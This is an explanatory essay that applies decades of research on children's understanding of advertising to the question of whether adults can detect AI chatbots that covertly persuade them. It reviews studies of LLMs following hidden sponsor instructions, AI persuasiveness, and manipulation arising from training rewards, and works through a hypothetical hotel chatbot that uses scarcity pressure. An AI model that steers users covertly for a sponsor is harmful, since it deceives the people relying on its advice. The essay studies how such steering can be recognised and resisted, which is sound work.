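# What research on children's advertising literacy implies for detecting AI persuasive intent

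## What it means to recognize an attempt to persuade

Advertising literacy is what a person knows about advertising, their attitude to it, and their ability to use both when an advertisement appears. Psychologists have studied it in children since the 1970s to find out at what age a child understands that advertisements exist to sell things, whether understanding this protects the child, and whether labels, warnings or lessons help. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers faced much the same questions when they ran experiments on adults talking to AI chatbots instructed to persuade them.

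In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a hotel in Midtown New York for under $200 a night. A sponsor has instructed the chatbot to favour one hotel out of five. The chatbot lists all five and praises the favoured one. It adds that rooms there are going fast and would be worth paying a little over the budget for, and the user books one.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, put American adults in nearly this position. Participants planned a three-night stay on a mock booking page with a chatbot. In each round the chatbot showed four ordinary hotels and one target hotel labelled "Featured". It had hidden instructions to recommend the target, encourage the user to pay extra if the price went over budget, and mention the other hotels only for comparison. Nobody spent real money, so the stakes were low. When participants explained their choices, they mentioned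 practical or personal reasons more often than anything to do with the AI. One who took the promoted hotel wrote that it was "within my budget", and one who turned it down wrote "Great location and fits the budget." Someone the chatbot had swayed could give the same explanation as someone who would have picked that hotel anyway.

### Five steps

Whether the user in the example recognized an attempt to persuade depends on what "recognized" means. It could be any of these:

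1. The user notices that the chatbot is promoting something, here one hotel out of five. Researchers call this advertising recognition.
2. The user knows that someone wants a sale.
3. The user knows that someone chose the wording to change what the user wants, for instance to make a rooftop bar matter to a person who asked for a cheap bed.
4. The user brings this knowledge to mind in time, while reading the recommendation and before booking. The term for this is activation.
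5. The user resists: discounts the praise, asks for the case against the hotel, or looks elsewhere.

People can know about a persuasive tactic without noticing when it is used on them. Many know that hotels pay for favourable placement but don't think of it while choosing a room. Whether a user books the room also doesn't show whether they noticed the persuasion. A user who noticed may still book because the hotel is good, and one who didn't may turn it down because it is too far from the theatre.

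Older research on television used a shorter list. The encyclopedia entry *Children and Advertising* says a child has to learn to tell commercials from programmes and to attribute persuasive intent to the commercials, with a matching degree of scepticism. The questions researchers put to children reveal gaps that this shorter list hides.

Recognizing an advertisement is different from understanding that someone wants to make a sale. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* measured the two separately after children watched a sponsored video featuring fish sticks. The average answer was 4.11 on a six-point scale, just on the "yes" side, for whether the video contained advertising or had a sponsor. It was 3.08, on the "no" side, for whether the video's purpose was to get people to buy the fish sticks. Some of that difference may come from the wording. One of the questions about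 selling was whether the video aimed to make children buy fish sticks with their own pocket money, and a child who understood sponsorship could reasonably answer no.

The difference between selling and persuading is better established. Selling intent is the aim to get someone to buy a product. Persuasive intent is the aim to change what someone thinks, wants or does, whether or not anything is for sale. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) asked 159 Dutch children aged eight to ten whether a commercial for chocolate spread was on television "to make you buy" the spread and whether it was there "to make you like" it. The children agreed more readily with the question about buying (3.39 on a four-point scale) than with the one about liking (2.92). In *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*,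 Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) found a much wider difference among 11- and 12-year-olds in Perth, Western Australia, where 90 percent could describe the selling intent of television advertising but only 40 percent showed awareness of its persuasive intent.

The difference also matters in the hotel example. A user who knows only that the hotel wants bookings might reason that all five hotels want bookings, and carry on. To become suspicious of the description itself, the user must also recognize that someone designed it to influence what the reader wants. When a chatbot argues about a tax or a vaccine, only persuasive intent applies, because nobody is selling anything.

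*Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* (Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the knowledge and attitudes a child has about advertising from the part that comes to mind when the child sees a particular advertisement. The knowledge includes what advertising is for, and the attitudes include scepticism towards advertising and dislike of it. Some researchers call this stored understanding persuasion knowledge, meaning a person's beliefs about who tries to persuade them, why, by what tactics, and how to respond. The term comes from the persuasion knowledge model, a theory in consumer research. On the account the paper adopts, most children from about 12 can recall such knowledge unprompted, while children between seven and eleven may have a fair amount of it and still need a prompt.

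Activation is also the hardest of the five to measure. If a researcher asks a child whether the video was trying to sell something, the question may give the child the idea. Hoek and colleagues therefore added an indirect task to their questionnaire. Any study that asks adults after a chat whether they noticed any steering has the same problem.

Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17 and found that greater understanding of advertising did not protect them against its effect on their attitudes to a brand or product. That is reason enough to require separate evidence that someone can resist persuasion.

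### Advertising without an edge, and three kinds of notice

Television gave children some help with noticing advertising. The Dutch channel whose programme Rozendaal and colleagues used in their experiment puts a short animation of a grey spotted monster called Olec between the programme and the commercials. A child who knows nothing about marketing can still learn that Olec means a change. Embedded advertising is built into a game, video, article or answer with no visible boundary, as when a YouTuber cooks with a sponsor's product in the middle of an ordinary day.

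A chatbot can make an advertisement even harder to separate from the content around it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that users of a search engine can scroll past sponsored results, block them or learn to recognize them. In a conversation, the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them. Removing the advertisement from the hotel list would mean removing some adjectives, a remark about availability and perhaps the drawback mentioned for each of the other four hotels.

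Regulators and designers usually respond to advertising of this kind with a notice. Three sorts come up again and again, and people easily run them together:

- A sponsorship label is a mark such as "Ad" or "Sponsored" saying that someone paid for the placement.
- An identity disclosure is a notice that the speaker or author is an AI.
- An intent disclosure is a notice of what the speaker is trying to make the listener believe or do. In the hotel example it might read: "This assistant has instructions to get you to book the Westin."

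The sponsorship label helps the user notice the persuasion attempt and infer that someone wants a sale. An identity disclosure helps with neither, because the user in the example already knows that the hotel advice comes from a machine and may trust it more for that reason. Only the intent disclosure states the persuasive intent directly, and even then the user has to keep it in mind for the rest of the conversation. The "Featured" mark that Fan and colleagues used is weaker than any of these disclosures, since a hotel could be featured because guests like it.

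Timing also varies, and a warning given before the message is called a forewarning. It may address the message's aim or its fairness. Rozendaal and colleagues wrote one of each for Olec to deliver. In one, children heard that "commercials want you to like and buy their products", which discloses intent in a child's words. In the other, they heard that commercials "are not always fair" and sometimes contain untruths.

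### Why the question arises now

OpenAI started piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026) and extended them to 31 European markets in August (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). Salvi and colleagues cite figures showing that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

Officially, these products don't work like the hotel example. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the platforms' own documentation in May 2026 and found a cautious approach, with sponsored units clearly labelled. But this restraint comes from the companies, not the models. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator's instructions nudged them towards it.

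How worrying that is depends partly on how persuasive the models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with skilled people. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk with a person, an AI instructed to persuade, or, as a control, an AI that talked about something non-political.

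Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled human persuaders to compete with an AI, including world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for about an hour and a half on real listeners, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. Across the first two experiments, the AI still moved opinions 13.9 points more than the control conversation did and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the second experiment, debaters also had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they remained 4.1 points behind. In the third experiment, professional fundraisers from a British firm, who had a median of about 10,000 previous conversations, trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

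| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Shift in opinion, compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

When Hackenburg and colleagues capped the length and speed of the AI's messages at the debaters' level, it did about as well as the coached debaters. The cap also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely. This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from how much it said than from cunning. The experiment did not vary the number of claims on its own, so the evidence for their role is correlational,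 but it fits the rest of the evidence well.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had collected for over many years. Compared with the control, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with listeners from the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared after four and a half months. The listeners were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, whereas people using a chatbot at home aren't paid to hear it out. The fading matters little for a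 hotel booking, because the user has to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

The experiments did not measure whether listeners recognized an attempt to persuade. Listeners did not learn whether their partner was an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask, because the question could have affected later conversations. Many listeners presumably saw that their partner was arguing for one side, and their views shifted anyway. The researchers did ask whether the partner had "lied or made things up", but the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

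### The comparison to be tested

A five-year-old watching a commercial may lack the concept of persuasive intent, the idea that a stranger would go to trouble to change what they want. The adult looking at five hotels has had that concept for decades and uses it on car dealers and politicians, but may lack a cue to apply it here. There is no Olec, the tone is helpful, and the recommendation answers a question the adult asked. If this is right, the two are equally undefended, but the adult needs a reminder to use the concept, which the child still has to learn.

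On that reading, an adult would be most like a ten-year-old, who has part of the concept and can use it when prompted. The comparison could fail in three ways. Adults may notice cues that children miss, such as more enthusiasm than the hotel deserves. Their concept may be narrower than it looks, tied to salesmen and commercial breaks, so that a reminder about advertising would not lead them to apply it to a machine that seems to have nothing to gain. Or they may notice the cue, understand it, and book the hotel anyway. In that last case the difficulty would be resisting persuasion, and better notices would do little to help.

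## Theories of how people recognize and resist persuasion

Older theories of persuasion described how messages change minds and paid little attention to what people know about persuasion. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) made that knowledge central. In the model, the target is the person someone is trying to persuade, and the agent is whoever the target holds responsible for the attempt. Viewers of a television commercial usually hold the company that sells the product responsible, but it is much less obvious whom people would hold responsible for a chatbot's attempt to persuade them.

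Targets draw on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge covers the subject of the message, such as what a decent room in Midtown costs. Agent knowledge is what the target believes about the persuader, including their goals and competence. Persuasion knowledge, such as insight into sales tactics, applies to any subject and any persuader. One kind can make up for a lack of another. A travel agent looking at the five hotels may need no insight into sales tactics to see that the favoured one is overpriced. The persuader draws on the same three kinds of knowledge, except that beliefs about the target replace beliefs about the agent.

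Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when a target first sees an act as a tactic. For example, a user who has never met the scarcity tactic takes the chatbot's remark that rooms are going fast as information about availability. Once the user has learned that sellers mention scarcity to hurry people, they see the same remark as a sales tactic. The user may then lose interest in the hotel description, wonder whether the remark is true, and think a little less of whoever made it.

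In the model, people cope with persuasion to reach their own goals, and this user's goal is to get a good room. Thinking about persuasion can even make a seller more believable if people find the tactic credible.

Adults don't use this knowledge consistently. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people with a lot on their minds were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive unless it was obvious. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports that people intent on avoiding losses are more watchful than people intent on gains, but that gain-seekers react much like the others once something makes them suspect manipulation.

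For the hotel chatbot, the model predicts that users will catch some kinds of steering far more often than others. People know the remark about rooms going fast from salespeople, so they can reinterpret it as a sales tactic. If the chatbot leaves out the favoured hotel's drawback, users have nothing to reinterpret. Users also need to know what the medium allows. Isaac and Calder (2023), in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, argue that because brands now appear inside entertainment and information, the model must include what consumers know about marketing in the media and the cues that bring this knowledge to mind. Someone who has never heard that a company can give a chatbot hidden instructions lacks that kind of knowledge, even if they understand car dealers' sales tactics well.

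### What children lack

Psychologists who study children disagree about what keeps children from being the competent consumers this model describes. Their answers lead to different expectations about adults.

The oldest theory is that young children can't yet take the advertiser's point of view. John's review *Consumer Socialization of Children* (1999) describes three stages, drawing on Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development and later work on how children learn to take other people's perspectives. In the perceptual stage, from about three to seven, children go by what they can see and may take a commercial for just a short, funny programme. In the analytical stage, from about seven to eleven, they can consider an advertiser's viewpoint as well as their own. In the reflective stage, from eleven to sixteen, they get better at weighing several viewpoints at once and taking the social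 setting into account.

On this account, an adult user finished the last stage long ago and should recognize persuasion by the hotel chatbot about as well as persuasion by a salesman. If adults miss the chatbot's persuasion as often as ten-year-olds miss embedded advertising, something other than developmental stage must explain it. Packer and colleagues add that the theory dates from a time when television was the main advertising medium. Researchers have questioned whether it applies to digital formats that blend advertising with entertainment, even for older children.

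In 1981, John, then publishing as Deborah Roedder, had offered a different explanation, based on whether people use the knowledge they have. Children under about eight are "limited processors", who have trouble using what they have learned even with help. Children of about eight to twelve are "cued processors", who need a prompt to use it. Teenagers and adults are "strategic processors", who don't need one.

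Read strictly, this too implies that adults can resist AI persuasion without help. But if a chat about hotels gives them no reason to think of persuasion, they may need a cue, as a ten-year-old does, and a short one should restore most of their ability to resist. Telling people that they are talking to an AI would be a poor cue for those with no experience of AIs that try to sell things.

Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018), in *Considering Children’s Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View*, distinguish dispositional advertising literacy, which is a person's stored knowledge about advertising, from situational advertising literacy, which is the use of that knowledge on a particular advertisement. Researchers have often used measures of the two interchangeably, which makes their results hard to compare. A survey of what adults know about advertising in chatbots would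 measure only the dispositional kind.

Moses and Baldwin (2005) distinguish between understanding an advertiser's intent and using that understanding. Understanding intent requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend, and they expect children to have enough of it by seven or eight. Using that understanding requires executive function, the mental control that lets a person hold information in mind, shift attention and restrain impulses. Executive function continues to mature well into adolescence. A nine-year-old may therefore be able to explain what a commercial is for but fail to think about its purpose while watching one for a toy.

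Adults have mature executive function, but demanding tasks can overload it. While reading long answers, comparing prices and writing replies, the hotel user also has to remember that the source may have a stake in the choice. Moses and Baldwin's account therefore predicts that steering will work better when users are tired or busy, and that a warning at the start will lose force as the conversation goes on. However, an adult can take time over a chat and reread it, whereas a child watching a television advertisement in the 1970s had thirty seconds and no way to go back.

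Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects*, doubt that knowing facts about advertising does much to protect children. They argue that children rarely think hard about advertising, and that much of it works through fun and feeling, so children don't use what they know about selling intent. They therefore expand advertising literacy to include activation, meaning actually using that knowledge, and attitudinal literacy, meaning scepticism and dislike. Attitudes work quickly because a child who finds commercials annoying can discount one without working out how it operates.

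For adults, this predicts that distrusting chatbots will protect people better than knowing how they work. An engineer who is fond of the assistant might book the favoured hotel as readily as anyone. But a user who discounts everything the chatbot wrote also ignores any accurate information about the other four hotels.

Zarouali and colleagues describe a more selective emotional skill, affective advertising literacy, which means noticing and controlling one's emotional reaction to advertising. In their example, a child enjoying a game that promotes a cereal realizes that the fun is meant to make them like the cereal. A chatbot user with the same skill would notice that the conversation was pleasant and ask whether that was a reason to like the hotel the chatbot recommended. Zarouali and colleagues also include a moral dimension, the ability to judge whether a tactic is appropriate. They advise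 against measuring this ability in children aged three to five, most of whom can't yet imagine that an advertiser might use an unfair tactic.

### Four conditions at once

Harris, Brownell and Bargh (2009) devised the Food Marketing Defense Model to explain why young people have such trouble resisting advertising for snacks and fast food. As Packer and colleagues summarize it, a person needs all four of awareness, understanding, ability and motivation to resist. Awareness means noticing the marketing and grasping that it aims to persuade. Understanding means knowing how marketing affects oneself and what would counter the effect, which is much more than knowing what an advertisement is for. Ability means having the mental capacity and energy to resist at that moment, and motivation means wanting to resist.

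If every condition is necessary, improving one of them may achieve very little. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions holds in 80 percent of encounters, independently of the others. All four then hold in 41 percent of encounters (0.8⁴). A label that made everyone aware of the advertising would raise this to 51 percent. If only 10 percent of people want to resist and the other conditions stay at 80 percent, resistance starts at 5 percent, and the same label raises it to 6 percent. The conditions are unlikely to be independent in practice, since learning that a hotel paid for its praise may itself make someone want to resist. But a label can still work as designed and change few decisions if the other conditions are rarely met.

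Motivation seems to be the weak point for chatbot users. Unlike most people who see a commercial, this user asked for the recommendation, and resisting it means doing the comparison the user hoped to avoid. The model therefore predicts that a notice will change few bookings unless it also makes checking easy.

One experiment could distinguish between several of these accounts. Halfway through a chat with an AI assistant, users would see a line saying that the assistant has instructions to get them to book the Westin. If adults resemble cued processors, who use what they know about persuasion only when prompted, the line should make them much better at resisting. If mental load is the problem, it should help for the next message or two and then wear off. If resistance depends mainly on attitudes, people who already dislike advertising should benefit most. Under the Food Marketing Defense Model,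 the line should do little for a user who likes the Westin and is in a hurry.

### Whose intent a chatbot's message carries

All these accounts assume there is someone to be suspicious of. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to get for dinner, and the partner names a restaurant that pays for the mention. If the user blames anyone for the suggestion, it will probably be the partner, even though the partner gains nothing from the meal.

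In the hotel example, several parties shape a single sentence. The sponsor pays for favourable treatment, and the travel company that deploys the chatbot gives it hidden instructions to provide that treatment. The developer trained the underlying model to follow a deploying company's instructions. Training may also have given the model a tendency to praise and hurry people, which nobody at these firms chose.

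Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, argue that Friestad and Wright developed their model with human agents in mind, so it doesn't fit generative social agents well. They propose the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which starts from an AI's "knowledge", meaning the information it uses to generate its replies. Self-knowledge covers the role and personality the AI is supposed to adopt, which, unlike a human persuader's, can come from written instructions. User-knowledge covers the person it is talking to, and context-knowledge covers the topic, the setting and ways of persuading. This information shapes how the AI tries to persuade, and the user responds both to the message and to the AI as a source.

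In a first test of the model, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with an agent based on GPT-4, which is now old. The researchers measured how much people reallocated resources in line with the agent's advice. People followed the advice more when the agent had information about them or about the options, mostly because they thought better of the agent and, in turn, of its message. Instructing the agent to be outgoing and assertive made no significant difference, but the study was small and the instructions may have been too weak to show one. Agents without details of the options sometimes invented recommendations.

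The test supports the link between what an AI has to work with and how well it persuades, but it can't show whose purpose the persuasion serves. Vonschallen and colleagues also separate situated knowledge, such as the contents of a prompt, from embedded knowledge, which an AI acquires in training, and this distinction is more useful for identifying that purpose. A sponsor's wishes would normally be situated, because they would arrive through the deploying company's instructions. A developer's influence and any tendencies that nobody chose are largely embedded.

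*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on manipulation that no designer intended and describes two ways it can arise. First, a model that learns from human writing also learns from manipulative writing. A chatbot might tell users that rooms are going fast because hotel websites often do. Second, training may reward the results of manipulation. The paper gives the example of a video recommender that gets people to stay with a long series because they have already put so much time into it. Similarly, a travel company might train its chatbot to increase completed bookings. If remarks about scarcity happened to produce more bookings, training would make such remarks more common without anyone having suggested it.

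### Whether intent needs a mind

Philosophers often treat persuasion as something a person can only do on purpose. On this view, a stranger whose chance remark changes your mind hasn't persuaded you. Likewise, an AI's output would count as persuasion only if the system, or someone behind it, meant to change the user's mind.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) includes the sender's intent in its general description of rational persuasion but not in its definition for AI. Under that definition, an AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper calls an output manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information,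 in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

*Artificial Influence* also leaves intent out of its definition of persuasion, and uses an example to show why. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not intended it to persuade him of this.

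Carroll and colleagues keep the concept of intent but redefine it so that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. For a chatbot, a causal diagram would show a path from its words through the user's beliefs to the reward. An incentive isn't enough to establish intent, because training may be too short, or the data too limited, for the system to learn to act on it. They stress that their definition of intent implies nothing about theory of mind or moral status in the machine, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

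Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to tell when a system "can be understood" in this way. They discuss one proposal that treats an action as roughly intentional if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option given its own objective and model of the world. Applying this to a language model would require extracting an objective and a world model, which are seldom accessible. They also discuss changing what the system's actions achieve and seeing whether it adapts.

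That approach would be easy to try on the hotel chatbot. A researcher could tell it that this user never believes claims that rooms are running out. If it drops the claim and praises the rooftop bar instead, still promoting the same hotel, then it is adjusting its words to win the booking. If it keeps saying that rooms are running out, it may only be repeating a pattern from its training data. One trial would prove little because the replies vary by chance, but a researcher could run hundreds.

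In this sense, a system has persuasive intent if its behaviour adjusts in pursuit of an effect on someone, even if it has no mind. The hotel example doesn't depend on this broader definition, because people at the sponsor and the travel company want the booking and use the chatbot to get it. The definition matters most when training has taught a system to pursue an effect that no person had in mind. A chatbot that only repeats the language of hotel websites lacks intent even under this definition, though its words may hurry the user just as effectively.

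### What a user could detect

Users see an AI's replies but not its instructions or training. Some of the features that El-Sayed and colleagues connect with AI persuasion, such as flattery and threats, are visible in the text. Others depend on information the user doesn't have. For example, a user can't tell from one reply whether facts were cherry-picked or left out to keep the answer short.

Asking a chatbot the same question again is of limited help in detecting persuasive intent. Suppose five hotels were equally good and an impartial chatbot picked among them at random. The chance that it would recommend the Westin in five separate conversations would be 1 in 3,125, so a user who got that result would have good reason to be suspicious. But if the Westin were the best value, an impartial chatbot should recommend it every time. To distinguish the two cases, the user would have to know how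 the hotels compare, which is what they were asking the chatbot.

Persuasion is even harder to recognize in a long relationship. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI can adjust its approach to each reply and, over prolonged use, shift a person's views in steps too small to notice. Friestad and Wright's change of meaning requires an act that the person can reinterpret as persuasion, and a slight bias spread over three months of conversations may never provide one.

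Even a user who recognizes a tactic can't tell from the wording where it came from. "Rooms are going fast" could come from any of the four sources, and identifying each would require different evidence.

| Source of the steering | How it reaches the reply | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Payment to the deploying company | A sponsorship label or the contract |
| Deploying company | Hidden instructions and the information it supplies | Publication of the instructions |
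| Developer | Choices about training data and rewards | Training records, or the same bias in other companies' products that use the model |
| Unplanned tendency | Patterns the model picked up in training | Repeated tests without a sponsor or instructions to promote anything |

Users can't access most of this evidence during a chat. Adults may therefore have plenty of persuasion knowledge but still lack agent knowledge, because they don't know whose goals to consider. They can also guess wrong. For example, someone who recognizes a scarcity tactic may infer that a sponsor paid for the remark when the chatbot was only repeating a pattern from its training data.

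Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. They warn that asking people how aware they are is unreliable, partly because people may be mistaken about what a system does, and even its designers don't fully understand it.

Manipulation can also work without being covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, which suggests that revealing the objective would end the manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation that stirs an emotion the person is aware of, but which pulls against their better judgement. For example, a user can hurry to book even though they know the chatbot is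 playing on their fear of missing out.

Under the definitions that El-Sayed and colleagues propose, users can check whether a reply gives sound reasons, which doesn't depend on who wanted it written. They can look up how many rooms are left and what the other four hotels cost without knowing whether the pressure came from a sponsor, a company or a tendency of the model.

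## Interview and picture studies of what children understand at each age

Stage theories predict the ages at which children come to understand advertising, and researchers have tested these predictions mostly by showing children commercials and asking about them. The results depend on how researchers define understanding. *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008) lists five requirements that Robertson and Rossiter set in 1974. A child must tell advertisements from programmes, know that someone is behind each advertisement, know whom it is for, see that it is symbolic, and be able to criticize the product. Most research since then has focused on whether children can recognize an advertisement and whether they know its purpose.

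### Telling advertisements from programmes

Children learn to pick out a television commercial well before they can explain one. Ali describes an experiment by Stutts and colleagues (1981), who showed children aged three, five and seven a Bugs Bunny cartoon containing a 30-second commercial for a milk drink. The children had to keep a hand on a red square for as long as they thought the commercial was on. The five- and seven-year-olds could do this, but the three-year-olds couldn't. Three-year-olds did better when Levin and colleagues (1982) played them a series of clips, half of them commercials, and had them tell the experimenter when a commercial was on. They scored above chance, and five-year-olds got 80 percent right.

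That 80 percent overstates what the five-year-olds knew. A child who only guessed would still have been right about half the time. If the children knew the answer for 60 percent of the clips and guessed on the rest, they would have gotten about half of those guesses right, for a total of 80 percent.

Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus (1998) found that about 90 percent of the five- to eight-year-olds they studied could distinguish commercials from programmes, but only 8 percent of the five- and six-year-olds could put the difference into words.

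Young children may be able to spot a commercial without knowing what one is. ChangeLab Solutions' *Child development and interactive marketing* points out that commercials differ from programmes in length, sound and visual effects, and that children might rely on these features alone. In 1988 Kunkel showed children a Flintstones cartoon with a commercial for Flintstones cereal, or a Smurfs cartoon with one for Smurfs cereal, and compared this with pairings in which the characters differed. Children had more trouble telling the commercial from the programme when the same characters appeared in both, and this was as true of seven- and eight-year-olds as of four- and five-year-olds.

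*Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2010) is one of the very few of these studies that gave children and adults the same test. It compared 294 children aged 8 to 12 with 198 adults aged 18 to 30, and found that most children recognized advertising as well as the adults did by the age of nine or ten. *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2009) describes the test, which comes from the same survey. Children watched three commercials and three programme fragments and answered "Is this a commercial?" after each. They averaged 5.50 out of 6, where guessing would give 3, so adults had little room to do better.

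### Knowing that an advertisement is there to sell

In 1973 Ward and Wackman interviewed children aged 5 to 12 with open questions such as "What is a commercial?" and "Why are commercials shown on TV?" They ranked a child's understanding as low if the child said that commercials entertain, medium if the child said that they inform, and high if the child said that they sell a product. When asked what a commercial is, two-thirds of the children aged 5 to 8 gave a low answer, and fewer than a tenth of those aged 9 to 12 gave a high one. Ali lists several other studies from the 1970s and early 1980s, including Robertson and Rossiter's, that used verbal questions and got similar results.

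Nearly forty years later, Carter and colleagues found far more understanding among children in Australia. They showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 from ten primary schools, then tested them with pictures and in discussion groups of three or four. By seven or eight, most children could describe the selling intent.

Children may have become more familiar with advertising over those decades, but the methods could account for much of the difference. A child who knows that the toy company wants money could still reasonably answer "What is a commercial?" with "It tells you about toys", and Ward and Wackman's ranking would place that child in the middle. Discussion groups may instead overstate what a child understands, since the child can pick up the answer from a classmate.

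Ranking the answers also assumes that advertising has one true purpose. *Exploring children's understanding of television advertising* (2008) reports on discussions and interviews with 52 Irish children aged seven to nine, who thought commercials served viewers and television channels as well as advertisers. Their view was reasonable, because commercials pay for programmes. A child who says commercials are there "for a break" may have noticed something true about television and not mentioned the advertiser. Smith (2024), in *Exploring Children's Advertising Literacy in the Contemporary Media Environment*, makes the broader criticism that research on children and advertising rarely looks beyond cognitive development.

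The Dutch survey used yes-or-no questions instead of open ones. After each of the three commercials, children answered "Does this commercial want you to buy" the product. They said yes an average of 2.47 times out of three, but the 12-year-olds still had not reached the adult level.

### Pointing instead of explaining

Since young children often know more than they can say, some researchers let them answer by pointing. In the best-known such study, by Donohue, Henke and Donohue (1980), children watched a cereal commercial and then saw two pictures, one of a shopping scene and one of a child watching television. The researchers asked which picture showed what the character in the commercial wanted them to do. About three-quarters of the two- and three-year-olds pointed to the shopping scene, as did three-quarters of the four- and five-year-olds and nearly all the six-year-olds. Later writers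 have often cited this result as evidence that very young children understand persuasive intent.

Ali gives several reasons for doubt. Donohue and colleagues didn't check whether children simply liked the shopping picture better. Ali also says that the shopping picture contained the advertised cereal and the television picture didn't, a flaw shared by the similar pictures in Macklin's 1985 repeat of the experiment. A three-year-old could therefore match one cereal packet to another without any idea of what a commercial is for. Even the right answer would be evidence of understanding selling intent at most, because a picture of a mother buying cereal shows a sale and not an attempt to change what a child wants.

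Then there is guessing. Suppose a share *k* of the children know the answer and always choose correctly, while the rest guess and are right with probability *g*. The share who choose correctly is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

and solving for the share who know gives

*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With two pictures, *g*, the chance of guessing right, is 0.5. If 75 percent of children point to the shopping scene, the formula implies that 50 percent knew the answer and half of the rest guessed right. Adding wrong pictures lowers *g*, so a high score becomes stronger evidence that children knew the answer.

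When Macklin offered preschoolers four pictures, only 12 percent chose the shopping scene, fewer than the 25 percent expected by chance. In 1987 she let preschoolers act out the commercial's purpose by walking to a play shop, a play kitchen or a play hot dog stand. About 40 percent of the five-year-olds chose the shop, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Bijmolt and colleagues offered three pictures but accepted two of them as correct, so the 69 percent success rate was barely better than chance.

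In *Children's understanding of advertising*, Owen, Auty and colleagues (2007) asked 136 children aged seven and ten what advertising was for, then showed them pictures of possible reasons. Many more children of both ages identified the selling purpose with pictures than in words, and the difference was larger among the seven-year-olds. Owen and colleagues concluded that seven-year-olds implicitly understand persuasive intent but can't articulate it.

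Ali reports that only 19 percent of the seven-year-olds mentioned persuasion in words, but 60 percent pointed to a picture of a child shaking a piggy bank to buy the advertised product. However, children could point to as many of the four pictures as they liked, and Ali calculates from the totals that they chose about two each. A child choosing two pictures at random would include the piggy bank half the time.

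| Study | Children | Choice | Chose the "right" answer | Expected from guessing | Share who knew, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues, 1980 | Ages 2 to 5 | One of two pictures | About 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Macklin, 1985 | Preschoolers | One of four pictures | 12% | 25% | None |
| Macklin, 1987 | Age 5 | One of three play areas | 40% | 33% | 10% |
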